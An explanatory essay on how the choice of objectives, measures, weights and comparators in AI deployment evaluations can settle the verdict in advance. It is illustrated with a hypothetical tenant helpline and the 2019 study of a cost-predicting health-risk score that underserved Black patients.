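# How the choice of evaluation objectives predetermines verdicts on AI deployments

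## Ends, means and measures in a deployment decision

A deployment evaluation is one or more tests that an organisation runs on an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help it decide whether to put the system into use. The organisation may be the company that built the system and is considering releasing it, or a hospital, city or firm that is considering adopting it. The technical details vary widely, but most evaluations have the same four parts. Evaluators start with a set of options, such as releasing the system, holding it back or carrying on with whatever does the job now. They judge how well each option does using quantities called measures. They interpret those measures with a rule, usually a threshold that the system must reach or a comparison with another option. The result is a verdict to release, adopt, restrict, delay or withdraw the system.

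Somebody chooses what an evaluation measures before there are any results, and that choice can predetermine the verdict. Suppose a system answers quickly and pleases its users but is occasionally badly wrong. It will pass an evaluation of speed and satisfaction, and anyone who knows the system could predict that without running the test. Arguments about evaluations tend to be about results, with fair questions such as whether the test was hard enough or whether the system had seen the questions before. It is harder to say how often the choice of measures predetermines the verdict on an AI system, and how often a bad verdict has some other cause, and discussing this properly takes some vocabulary.

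Most of the vocabulary comes from decision analysis. *Academic coaching and decision analysis* dates the discipline to the early 1960s, when people began to apply decision theory to complicated real problems. One branch deals with decisions that have several conflicting objectives. *Multi-criteria analysis*, a manual for British public servants, divides this work into eight steps: establish who is deciding and why, identify the options, identify the objectives and criteria, describe how each option performs, weight the criteria, combine the weights and scores, examine the results, and check how much the results change when the scores or weights do. Testing an AI system is part of describing how the options perform, which happens after the analysts have decided what counts as performing well.

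Suppose a city's staff answer a telephone helpline for tenants. Callers wait a long time, but most eventually get sound advice. The city must choose between keeping this arrangement and using a supplier's AI voice system, which answers at once and is always patient but sometimes gets the law wrong. For instance, it might tell a tenant that they have a month to answer an eviction notice when they have a week.

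### What people want, and why they want it

Most people facing a decision look for options first and think about what they want only when they weigh the pros and cons. Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, calls this habit alternative-focused thinking and considers it backward in *Value-Focused Thinking*, a column for engineers in the oil and gas industry. His own method, value-focused thinking, starts with a list of everything that the people concerned care about in the decision and only then turns to the options. Decisions about AI seem especially prone to the backward order, because a hospital or city often has a finished product and its test scores to consider before anyone there has worked out what the product is for.

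The next step is to sort the listed objectives into fundamental objectives and means objectives. Keeney defines a fundamental objective as something "important to you in and of itself", such as life or health. A means objective matters only because it helps to achieve a fundamental one. An analyst can tell them apart by asking why each objective is important. If the answer names another objective, the first is a means, and the analyst asks the same question about the second. If the only answer is that the decision is meant to achieve this sort of thing, the objective is fundamental.

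Keeney's example is an oil pipeline. Following authorised safety procedures is a means to sound construction, which is a means to fewer accidents during operation. Fewer accidents are a means to less loss of life, less environmental damage, and more hours in which the pipeline is working, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. The ends in this example are reducing loss of life, environmental damage and costs, and raising revenue.

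It matters that the helpline picks up quickly because callers who wait too long hang up, and a tenant who hangs up gets no help with the eviction notice. The city's officials would find it odd to be asked why that help matters, which is a fair sign that the chain of reasons ends there. Speed is therefore mostly a means, though it may also be a small end in its own right, since nobody enjoys spending forty minutes on hold.

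An objective can be too narrow or too broad to guide a decision well. A chapter-by-chapter summary of Keeney's book, also called *Value-Focused Thinking*, uses the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency and carbon monoxide. The agency might aim to reduce emissions of the gas, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or the illness it causes. Each broader aim gives the agency more options, because there are more ways to prevent the illness than to cut emissions. But quality of life is too broad an aim for deciding what to have for dinner, because most ways of improving it have nothing to do with dinner, even though it matters to the choice. *A road map for designing and implementing a biological monitoring program*, a guide for ecologists, takes a rule for when to stop broadening an objective from the decision analyst Robin Gregory and his colleagues: a good fundamental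 objective is the broadest one that the options directly influence and that the decision maker controls.

For the helpline, the possible objectives range from "pick up quickly", through "get callers through to someone" and "solve callers' problems without harmful error", to "reduce homelessness in the city". Homelessness depends on rents, wages and courts, so an evaluation that used it would probably find no difference between the AI system and the staff. An evaluation that used picking up quickly would find an enormous difference, but the city would learn very little from it about whether tenants keep their homes. Solving problems without harmful error is at about the right level. People make a judgement about which level to use, knowingly or not, before the first test call.

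The distinction between ends and means is to some extent relative to the person. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) point out in *Generating Objectives* that "increase my knowledge" is a means for a student who wants a pay rise and an end for a student who likes knowing things, though both face the same decision about the same course. Similarly, a lonely caller may value the conversation itself, whatever happens to the tenancy. Asking "why is that important?" therefore reveals what particular people want from a helpline rather than facts about helplines, and different people can answer differently, so it matters a good deal whom the city asks. The question is still worth asking, because an official who says that speed is important but cannot say what it is important for has learned something useful about the evaluation plan.

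### The hierarchy and the network

Analysts usually arrange the sorted objectives in two separate drawings, and people confuse them constantly.

The objectives hierarchy is a tree that contains only fundamental objectives and divides broad ones into more specific ones. For example, solving tenants' problems divides into solving problems about eviction, repairs and deposits. The means-ends network uses arrows to show what contributes to what. Answering calls quickly leads to fewer abandoned calls, which leads to more problems solved. Better staff training leads to fewer errors and also to shorter calls. The network can't be a tree because one means can contribute to several ends, and one end can have several means.

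*Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions, from a textbook by Robert Clemen and Terence Reilly, that help in drawing a network and a hierarchy of objectives. In the network, "Why is that important?" leads towards the ends, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads back towards the means. In the hierarchy, "What do you mean by that?" leads down to more detail, and "Of what more general objective is this an aspect?" leads back up.

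The usual mistake is to include a means in the tree of objectives. *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), from the British civil service's Government Analysis Function, illustrates this with a fictional crisis response and training centre. Under "maximise training capacity", the centre can list indoor and outdoor capacity, because those are kinds of training capacity. It should not list the number of trainers, because hiring trainers is only one way to get capacity, and an option that provided capacity another way would look worse than it is.

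In *Identifying fundamental goals of childbirth care for women with higher body weight*, Wyss, Inauen and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 people in Switzerland: seven women with a body mass index of 30 or more, nine midwives and five obstetricians. The researchers collected everyone's goals, merged duplicates, removed items that were not goals, arranged the rest in a means-ends network, and asked why each one was important in this decision. They identified eight fundamental goals, which included low complication rates for mother and child, a good psychosocial experience of care, a good start to bonding and breastfeeding, low physical strain on staff, and low costs. The researchers note that existing guidelines had focused mostly on biomedical goals. An evaluation based on those guidelines could have been medically sound and still have left out much of what these women, midwives and obstetricians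 wanted from a birth.

Wyss and colleagues had the advantage of asking other people. Bond and colleagues found that people who only write down their own objectives leave out nearly half of them.

### Measures

Objectives are stated in words, so evaluators need a measure (decision analysts often say "attribute") for each fundamental objective. Measures come in three kinds. A natural measure counts the thing itself in commonly used units, such as annual profit in dollars. A constructed measure is a scale created because no natural one exists; the Government Analysis Function gives the example of Technology Readiness Levels, which rate how mature a technology is. A proxy measures one thing to stand for another that is harder to measure. In the fictional crisis centre example, the distance to the nearest trunk road stands for the quality of transport connections.

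The same number can be a different kind of measure depending on what is being evaluated. Calls per hour is a natural measure of how many calls a helpline handles, but a rather poor proxy for how much good it does, because a system can handle a great many calls by giving short wrong answers. A caller rating from one to five is a constructed measure of satisfaction, but it becomes a proxy if the city uses it to judge whether callers got correct advice. Most callers ring because they don't know the law, so they cannot tell whether the advice is correct.

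*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* lists five properties of a good measure: it is unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Seconds to pick up is unambiguous, easy to understand and very operational, since the telephone exchange records it for free. Its only real failing as a measure of problems solved is that it is not direct. A direct measure would be to ring a sample of tenants two months later and ask whether their problems were solved, but this is slow and expensive, and some tenants will have moved. The easiest measures to collect are often the least direct, so an evaluation can fill up with proxies without anyone being lazy or dishonest.

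Proxies also cause a subtler problem. *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987) takes up an argument by Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose 1976 book was the first full account of multi-criteria decision analysis. To say how much better one level of a proxy is than another, people have to work out what each level would mean for what they really care about. This reasoning is complicated, they mostly do it without noticing, and it can bias their answer. For example, the value of a helpline answering in ten seconds rather than five minutes depends on how many people hang up after one minute, and on who they are.

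Even a natural measure involves a value judgement. The summary of *Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of minimising loss of life. Counting deaths gives equal weight to saving a ten-year-old and saving an eighty-year-old, while counting years of life lost (66 and 6, on the book's figures) gives saving the child eleven times the weight. Both measures are respectable, and a choice between two safety programmes could depend on which one the analyst happened to pick. Likewise, a helpline that counts each solved problem as one gives a lost parking permit the same weight as an eviction.

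Some measures omit whole objectives. Keeney notes in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people who develop air pollution standards have usually concentrated on parts per million of various pollutants. If they asked the people affected, they would find concerns about health, visibility and jobs. Parts per million is at least a proxy for health, but it doesn't measure effects on jobs.

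### Adding up the scores

After choosing objectives and measures, the evaluators convert each raw measurement into a score and combine the scores. The conversion is rarely linear. In the Government Analysis Function's fictional crisis centre, an increase from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points out of 100, while an increase from 180 to 200 adds only about 10, because the centre is already coping. Scores here run from 0 for the worst level worth considering to 1 for the best.

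The standard way to combine them is a weighted sum:

V = Σ wᵢvᵢ = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

V is the overall value of an option, vᵢ is its score on objective i, and wᵢ is the weight of that objective. The weights add up to 1. For the helpline, the scores are these:

| | AI system | Staffed line |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Caller rating | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Problem solved without harmful error | 0.5 | 0.9 |

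Suppose first that the city looks only at speed and caller rating and weights them equally. The AI system scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.85. The staffed line scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55. The AI system scores much higher, so the city buys it.

Suppose a council member asks what the helpline is for, and the city adds "problem solved without harmful error" as a criterion with a weight of 0.5, leaving 0.25 each for speed and rating. The AI system now scores 0.225 + 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.675, and the staffed line scores 0.1 + 0.175 + 0.45 = 0.725. The city therefore keeps its staff, although both services perform exactly as they did in the first calculation.

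Let w be the weight given to the new objective, with speed and rating sharing the rest equally. The AI system's total is 0.85(1 − w) + 0.5w, and the staffed line's is 0.55(1 − w) + 0.9w. The two are equal when 0.3 = 0.7w, so the break-even weight is 3/7, or about 0.43. The AI system scores higher below that weight, and the staffed line scores higher above it. People with a vague disagreement about priorities can therefore discuss a fairly sharp question, which is whether solving tenants' problems without harmful error deserves more than 43 percent of the weight.

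Weighting objectives is only precise if people know what a weight means, and mostly they do not. The Government Analysis Function regards it as a beginner's mistake to ask simply how important each objective is. Anything with "safety" in its name will get a huge weight, even if the best and worst options hardly differ on it. The valid approach, swing weighting, is to ask how much it would be worth to go from the worst level to the best on one criterion, compared with doing the same on another. According to the summary of Keeney's book, it means nothing to say that minimising casualties is five times as important as minimising costs. A meaningful comparison specifies amounts, for example that saving five million dollars is as desirable as preventing one casualty.

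In the helpline example, changing the scales without changing the weights alters the result. Analysts often stretch each scale so that the best option under comparison scores 1 and the worst scores 0. With two options, the AI system then scores 1 on speed, 1 on caller rating and 0 on problems solved, and the staff score the reverse. If the weights stay at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the two options tie at 0.5 each, though the helpline itself hasn't changed. Caller rating causes the problem. The two options differed by only a tenth of the old rating scale, but that difference now spans the whole new scale and still carries a quarter of the weight. If the analyst recalculates the weights to reflect the size of each difference on the old scales, they become about 0.36, 0.07 and 0.57, and the staff win again by 0.57 to 0.43. *Multi-criteria analysis* is right that the choice of scale should not affect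 the ranking, but only if the weights are adjusted to match.

It also matters whose weights these are. The Government Analysis Function separates two roles. Subject matter experts judge how well the options perform and, in that role, should not express their own preferences. Only the preferences of "decision stakeholders" go directly into the model. In the helpline case, the engineers might be the experts and the city's finance officers the decision stakeholders, while tenants could easily have neither role.

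The weighted sum is also valid only if people can judge an option on one criterion without knowing how it did on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives the example of a trifle. The pleasure of eating one depends on the proportions of jelly, custard and sponge, so it is not the sum of the pleasures of eating each. In practice, the warning sign is a stakeholder who keeps saying "it depends". A housing lawyer who is asked how much a faster helpline is worth will say that it depends on whether the advice is right, because a fast wrong answer about an eviction notice may be worse than no answer. According to the summary of Keeney's book, this kind of dependence generally means that the analyst has either overlooked a fundamental objective or included a means among the ends.

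### Counting speed twice

A means can easily get into the list of objectives. Suppose the city's operations manager notices that the evaluation doesn't cover throughput and asks for "calls per hour". The request sounds reasonable, and the data are free. The AI system scores 0.9 and the staff 0.4, the same as on speed, because calls per hour is another measure of speed. The analyst gives it the same weight as speed, 0.25, then divides all the weights by 1.25 so that they add up to 1. Speed, calls per hour and caller rating now have weights of 0.2 each, and problems solved has 0.4.

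The AI system gets 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.16 + 0.2 = 0.72, and the staffed line gets 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.14 + 0.36 = 0.66. The AI system scores higher again, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

The weight on problems solved fell from 0.5 to 0.4, which was enough by itself to take it below the old break-even point of about 0.43. The break-even point also rose to about 0.48, because more of the remaining weight is now where the AI system is strongest. Speed became more important because it appeared in two rows, although nobody said that it should.

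Keeney's rule is to leave means objectives out of an evaluation that already includes the ends they serve, because including both counts the same benefit twice. If picking up quickly matters because it leads to more solved problems, then a count of solved problems already includes whatever good the speed did. Scoring speed as well credits the AI system twice for that good, and credits it even on calls where speed did no good. Strictly applied, the rule makes even the first row for speed suspect, not just the second. If speed is dropped, and rating and problems solved keep their original ratio of one to two, the staffed line wins by 0.83 to 0.60, a much wider margin than the 0.725 to 0.675 of the three-objective version.

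Speed should stay in the evaluation, but only to account for the tenant's wasted time. *Multi-criteria analysis* gives a test for double counting, using a drug company as its example. Suppose two compounds cost the same to develop, would earn the same money and match on everything else, except that one meets a greater unmet medical need. If the company still prefers that one, it values medical need beyond the money, and the two criteria are not double counting. Now suppose two helplines solve exactly the same problems with exactly the same errors, one after ten seconds and the other after forty minutes. Nearly everyone would prefer the quick one, so speed has some value apart from the problems solved. The people who set its weight have to consider only that separate value, which is difficult and a good reason to call the objective "less waiting" instead of "speed".

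Evaluators can also guard against this by weighting the broad objectives first and then dividing each weight among its parts. If "speed" has a total weight of 0.25, adding calls per hour splits it into 0.125 and 0.125, and the staff still win by 0.725 to 0.675. This method also helps counter splitting bias, people's tendency to give an objective more total weight once someone has divided it into parts. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, describes experts working from higher-level objectives down to lower-level ones for this reason. Evaluators who use nine operational measures and one measure of harm for an AI system have probably given operations most of the weight, even if they didn't intend to.

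### When the objectives settle the verdict

The choice of objectives predetermines a verdict when people could have foreseen the scores, and one defensible set of weighted objectives would lead to approval while another would lead to rejection. The term needs a definition because people can easily apply it to any evaluation whose result they dislike.

Whether the verdict could be foreseen depends on what the city knew beforehand. It could have known before any formal evaluation that the AI system picks up at once and that the staff seldom get the law wrong. It may not have known how well the AI system solves problems. With the weights at 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, the AI system beats the staffed line if it scores above 0.6 on problems solved. If the supplier's earlier trials showed a score near 0.5, the verdict followed from the choice of objectives. If nobody knew whether the score would be 0.3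 or 0.8, the objectives alone would not have settled the verdict, and the city would have had to run the test.

The definition would be trivial without the word "defensible", since anyone can reverse any verdict by adding a silly objective. A set of objectives is defensible if each item still belongs after someone asks "why is that important?", if no benefit is counted twice, and if someone affected by the decision could explain the set to the others without embarrassment. The version with calls per hour fails this standard, because its different verdict came from a mistake in the analysis that a competent reviewer would have caught. The version with only speed and caller rating is weak too, though managers do defend such lists, usually by saying that someone else has already checked the accuracy.

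Two councillors can agree on all three objectives and on every score, yet reach opposite verdicts because they weight the objectives differently. If one gives a weight of 0.5 to solving problems without harmful error, the other gives it 0.4, and each divides the rest equally between the other two objectives, the first favours the staff by 0.725 to 0.675 and the second favours the AI system by 0.71 to 0.69. Neither is being unreasonable, and more testing of the same kind will not resolve their disagreement.

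Often, though, the choice of objectives does not determine the verdict. The clearest case is dominance, where one option does at least as well as another on every criterion and better on at least one. If the AI system scored 0.95 on problems solved, against the staff's 0.9, it would lead in every row of the table. It would then win at any weights, even if the city dropped one or two rows. *Multi-criteria analysis* warns that dominance is rare in practice. Dominance also holds only for the criteria on the list. In the Government Analysis Function's fictional example, two of the six options are worse than another option on every criterion, but the guide calls it premature to eliminate them because cost was not among the criteria.

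Even when neither option dominates the other, the break-even weight may lie outside the range that anyone would defend. If every councillor wanted at least half the weight on solving problems, the staffed line would win for all of them, whatever exact weight each chose. A sensitivity check is therefore worth doing. The analyst varies the weights within reason and sees whether the ranking changes. If it does not, the complaint that the choice of objectives rigged the result is wrong, at least for the listed objectives.

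### Thresholds, comparators and blocking measures

So far the verdict has come from comparing two totals. Many evaluations work differently, and each variation gives someone another chance to decide the verdict before testing begins.

Thresholds are the most familiar. An evaluator can set a minimum on a single measure, and *Multi-criteria analysis* explains that an option below it is ruled out because better performance elsewhere cannot compensate. If the minimum is 0.6 on problems solved, the AI system fails however fast it is. If it is 0.5 on speed, the staff fail despite scoring 0.9 on problems solved. Thresholds make sense for objectives that people refuse to trade away. But the manual also notes that deciding where a special level of performance begins is somewhat arbitrary, and here that choice directly affects the verdict. The same is true of a pass mark on the total score, which the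 AI system meets at 0.65 but not at 0.70.

The choice of comparator can matter even more. All the calculations above set the AI system against the staffed line, but the staff go home at six. After that the alternative is a phone that nobody answers, which might score 0 on speed, 0.2 on rating and 0.1 on problems solved, for a total of 0.10 on the weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Against that the AI system's 0.675 looks splendid, and since it is ahead on every row, no change of weights can reverse the result. (A change of objectives still can. An unanswered phone never gives anyone wrong legal advice, so if the city scored harmful errors separately from solved problems, the silent phone would come out on top in one row.)

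An evaluation that compares only the product with the present service leaves out any better option that nobody has thought of yet. Keeney observes that people can choose nothing better than the best option under consideration, and he wants them to use their objectives to invent new ones. Suppose the AI system answered every call, dealt with the simple ones and passed anything about eviction to a person. If that arrangement scored 0.8 on all three objectives, it would total 0.8 at any weights, more than either the AI system alone or the staffed line in the three-objective version.

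Finally, only some measures, called blocking measures, can stop a release if the system fails them; the rest are just recorded. A safety team may test the AI system carefully for harmful errors, find many, and put the figure in an appendix, while the decision to release depends on speed and caller rating. The weight on harmful errors in the formula is then zero, and the totals are again 0.85 to 0.55. This is harder to spot than leaving the objective out, because readers will see that somebody tested for harmful errors and may assume that the result affected the decision. It is therefore worth finding out which numbers in a published evaluation could have changed the decision.

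### Missing objectives, poor proxies and changed conditions

A system can pass its evaluation and then do harm for three different reasons, which have different remedies. Sometimes the evaluators were testing for the wrong thing, but that is not always the explanation.

An objective is missing when the evaluation leaves out something that stakeholders care about. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the outcome, including people who never use the system. For example, the city tests speed and caller rating, buys the AI system, and discovers the eviction notices later.

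A proxy is poor when evaluators name the right objective but choose a measure that fails to track it. Suppose the city did list "problem solved" as an objective, and counted a problem as solved if the tenant did not ring again within a fortnight. The count would include tenants who got good advice, but also tenants who gave up or who followed bad advice and had not yet found out.

Changed conditions are a separate problem, in which the measure is sound but the evaluators take it in circumstances unlike those of use. Perhaps lawyers properly graded the AI system's advice on each of a few hundred practice calls about repairs and deposits, all in clear English. When the line opened in January, the callers were frightened, spoke over a bad connection and mostly wanted to know about eviction.

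One way to tell these faults apart is to imagine repairing the evaluation one step at a time. The first step is to take the same measures in the conditions of real use. If the problem now shows up, the fault was changed conditions. If it does not, the next step is to measure every listed objective perfectly in those conditions. If the problem shows up then, the fault was a poor proxy. If the evaluation would still have approved the deployment, an objective was missing.

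A missing objective is the only clear case where the choice of objectives fixes the verdict. A poor proxy comes close, since somebody also chose it before the test, and people who knew the measure could often have predicted the result. But evaluators can correct a poor proxy by choosing a better measure, without changing what they want. Changed conditions count against predetermination, because the evaluators may have had exactly the right objectives and still got the wrong answer.

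In practice, a missing objective can be hard to tell from a poor proxy, because evaluators do not always write their objectives down. If the city's plan mentions only caller ratings, the evaluators may have forgotten about correct advice, or they may have taken the ratings as a sign of it. The fairest rule is to go by what they stated at the time. If they named correct advice as an objective and used ratings to stand for it, the ratings were a poor proxy. If nobody named it, the objective was missing, even if someone later claims to have had it in mind. Some failures will have more than one cause, and the test is then which repair, made alone, would have changed the verdict.

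## A health-risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

By 2019 many American health systems were using software to choose patients for high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra primary care appointments and dedicated nurses to coordinate their care. These programmes are expensive and places are scarce, so health systems want to fill them with the patients who will benefit most. One widely used commercial score ranked patients by predicting how much their medical care would cost over the coming year.

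It was normal to judge health-risk scores by how accurately they predicted cost. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries used that standard to compare ten of the most widely used scores, including this one. A hospital that relied on the comparison would have learned very little about which score was best at finding the patients who most needed a nurse.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial health-risk score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had its inputs, its outputs, the quantity it predicted, and records of what later happened to the patients. Outside researchers rarely get all of this for a commercial product. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

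### Accurate about cost and wrong about illness

The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. Most had commercial insurance, and the rest had Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers older people. The score used each patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but it did not use race.

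The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who saw some background information and considered whether to enrol them.

To test for racial bias, the researchers asked whether Black and White patients with the same score went on to have the same outcome on average. If R is the score and Y is the outcome, the score is unbiased when

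E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where E stands for the average. (There are other definitions of fairness, and a model usually cannot satisfy all of them at once, which became a practical problem in Amsterdam's test of a welfare-screening model.) The formula leaves open what Y should be, and here the answer depended on it entirely.

The score did well when evaluated against cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to cost similar amounts. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But the score did badly when evaluated against illness. Black patients at the 97th percentile had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. The researchers calculated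 from earlier studies that the gap in diabetes severity alone implies a 30 percent difference in death rates.

Both results can be true because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12 percent more. Among patients with the same number of conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

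Everyone in the sample was insured, so lack of insurance can't explain this. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two groups of causes. Poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic, take time off work or find childcare. Race can also affect care directly, through patients' distrust of the health system or doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors. Patients who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

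A more accurate model would not have helped, because even a model that predicted bills perfectly would rank two equally sick patients differently if their bills differed.

### How many places it cost

The researchers then simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced White patients above the automatic cut-off with Black patients below it who had more chronic conditions, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of the group above the cut-off rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent.

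A better score would probably not have achieved the second figure, though people often quote it as if one would have. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have that year, which can't be known in advance. Models that have to predict illness also raise the Black share, but by much less.

Doctors had a say in who enrolled, but their choices did little to correct the ranking. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9 percent.

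### Three targets and three lists of patients

A model's target, or label, is the quantity it learns to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their targets: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. None of the models used race. The researchers trained them on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

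| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting its own target and reasonably good at predicting the others, so a buyer could have justified choosing any of them on overall accuracy. But the Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

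Choosing a target therefore means choosing an objective. Suppose a hospital applies the weighted sum from the helpline example to the table's percentages for cost and chronic illness, with a weight of w on illness and 1 − w on cost. The total-cost model scores highest if w is below about 0.48, and the chronic-conditions model scores highest if w is above about 0.54. The avoidable-cost model scores highest in between, but the estimates are too imprecise to take that narrow range seriously. Two hospital boards with moderately different priorities would choose different models from the same results, and so would assign the nurses to different patients.

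The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. They planned to put a better version into a future round of development, but the 84 percent reduction comes from an experiment and does not show that anyone's care improved.

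### Is cost a legitimate end?

A means-ends network for the programme has three main chains:

- Enrolling patients who can benefit → better control of chronic illness → fewer acute crises → longer and healthier lives
- Fewer acute crises → fewer emergency visits and hospital stays → lower spending
- Enrolling patients → more primary care and help at home → higher spending

The last chain is there because, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, these programmes do not reduce costs overall. They mostly prevent the crises that lead to catastrophic spending, and they increase some other spending.

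An insurer could defend the score by pointing out that lower spending is one of the goals in this network. The insurer pays for the care, and if it runs out of money, it can't fund nurses for any patient. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) accepts that some developers explicitly want to find expensive patients to reduce total costs, and Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable for a programme that is partly meant to save money.

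The problem with this defence is that the goal is to lower costs, while the score predicted which patients would have high costs. A patient on regular dialysis will be expensive next year whether or not a nurse calls every week. A patient with badly controlled diabetes may cost little this year, but a nurse might prevent a long hospital stay. An insurer that cared only about money should want to know how much enrolment would save. Total cost is a rather poor guide to that, and avoidable cost is a better one. The model trained to predict avoidable cost captured 21.5 percent of avoidable costs, against 18.7 percent for the total-cost model. It also selected a group with a larger share of Black patients and more chronic illness. On this evidence, total cost was a questionable target even for an insurer with no interest in health.

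Predicted total cost would be the right measure for a different decision, such as setting next year's budget, so the same score could be excellent for the finance department and poor for the nurses.

Even with a better measure of savings, the programme that saves the most money may not do the most for health. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), an earlier abstract of the same research, traces the problem to this difference between private and social objectives, with hospitals and insurers concentrating on cost while society also cares about patients' health. An insurer is entitled to consider money, but patients and the public have an interest in how much weight it gets.

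### Illness is a proxy too

The programme is supposed to help the people who will benefit most from it, so even a score that predicted illness would not measure that aim directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that health systems cannot observe how much a patient would benefit, so they assume that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Many of them then assume that the patients with the greatest costs have the greatest needs. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost avoids the second assumption but still relies on the first.

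The first assumption could easily fail for particular patients. Someone with eight chronic conditions may already have excellent doctors, or may be too ill for better coordination to help much, while someone with two neglected conditions may gain a great deal. To measure benefit, a health system would have to compare outcomes for similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by allocating some places at random. That would take longer than counting diagnoses, and some people would object to a lottery for medical help, although many suitable patients already miss out because places are so scarce.

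Recorded illness also depends on access to doctors, because a condition is recorded only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a person with diabetes. The model underestimates the true risk of diabetes in every group, but especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Something similar may have happened at the hospital in the 2019 study, where Black patients were sicker on average than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). If so, counting chronic conditions understated the racial gap in illness. The laboratory results partly protect against this problem, but a hospital has results only for people it has tested.

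These doubts weaken the 46.5 percent figure more than the main finding. Care management is meant to improve conditions like uncontrolled blood pressure and severe diabetes, so it is hard to believe that the sicker Black patients would generally have gained less than healthier White patients with the same score. But 46.5 percent is the right Black share only if the number of chronic conditions is the right measure of benefit, which nobody has established.

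### A poor proxy, with a complication

The score accurately predicted cost for the hospital's own patients while the hospital was using it, so changed conditions do not explain the failure. Repeating the same test in real use would not have revealed the problem.

According to Obermeyer and colleagues, the score's stated goal was to predict complex health needs. A perfect measure of need would have immediately shown that cost was a poor proxy. It would also have given equally needy patients equal scores, which would have dealt with the racial gap without anyone adding racial equality as an objective.

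The January 2019 abstract, however, attributes the fault to "the choice of labels, not their measurement", and that choice to what hospitals and insurers wanted. If "health needs" just meant spending, then patients' health was missing from the objectives. The financial incentives make this believable, and it may well be true of some buyers. Still, it seems fairer to judge the developers by the goal they stated, and the manufacturer was able to try a different target without announcing a different purpose.

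The case also nearly fits the definition of a predetermined verdict. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew this, and knew that the score's target was cost, could have predicted that the score would do well on cost, which supports adopting it, and badly on illness, which supports changing it.

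### Practice and rules by late 2026

Researchers have since developed ways to check the choice of target. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether a model's target is a suitable proxy for patients' needs or outcomes. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity that compares possible targets before anyone builds a full model. Its developers applied it to total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions, and report that 1,024 patient records were enough to identify the least biased of the three.

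KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of American medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. Whatever the merits of that change elsewhere, it would not have affected this score, which already excluded race as an input.

Federal rules partly share this limitation. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, among other characteristics, in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these include tools for assessing patients' health and deciding who is eligible for care. Since May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race,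 sex, age or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The cost score used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to make reasonable efforts to identify it. But race was not an input, so a hospital that examined only the inputs could have missed the problem with using cost as the target.

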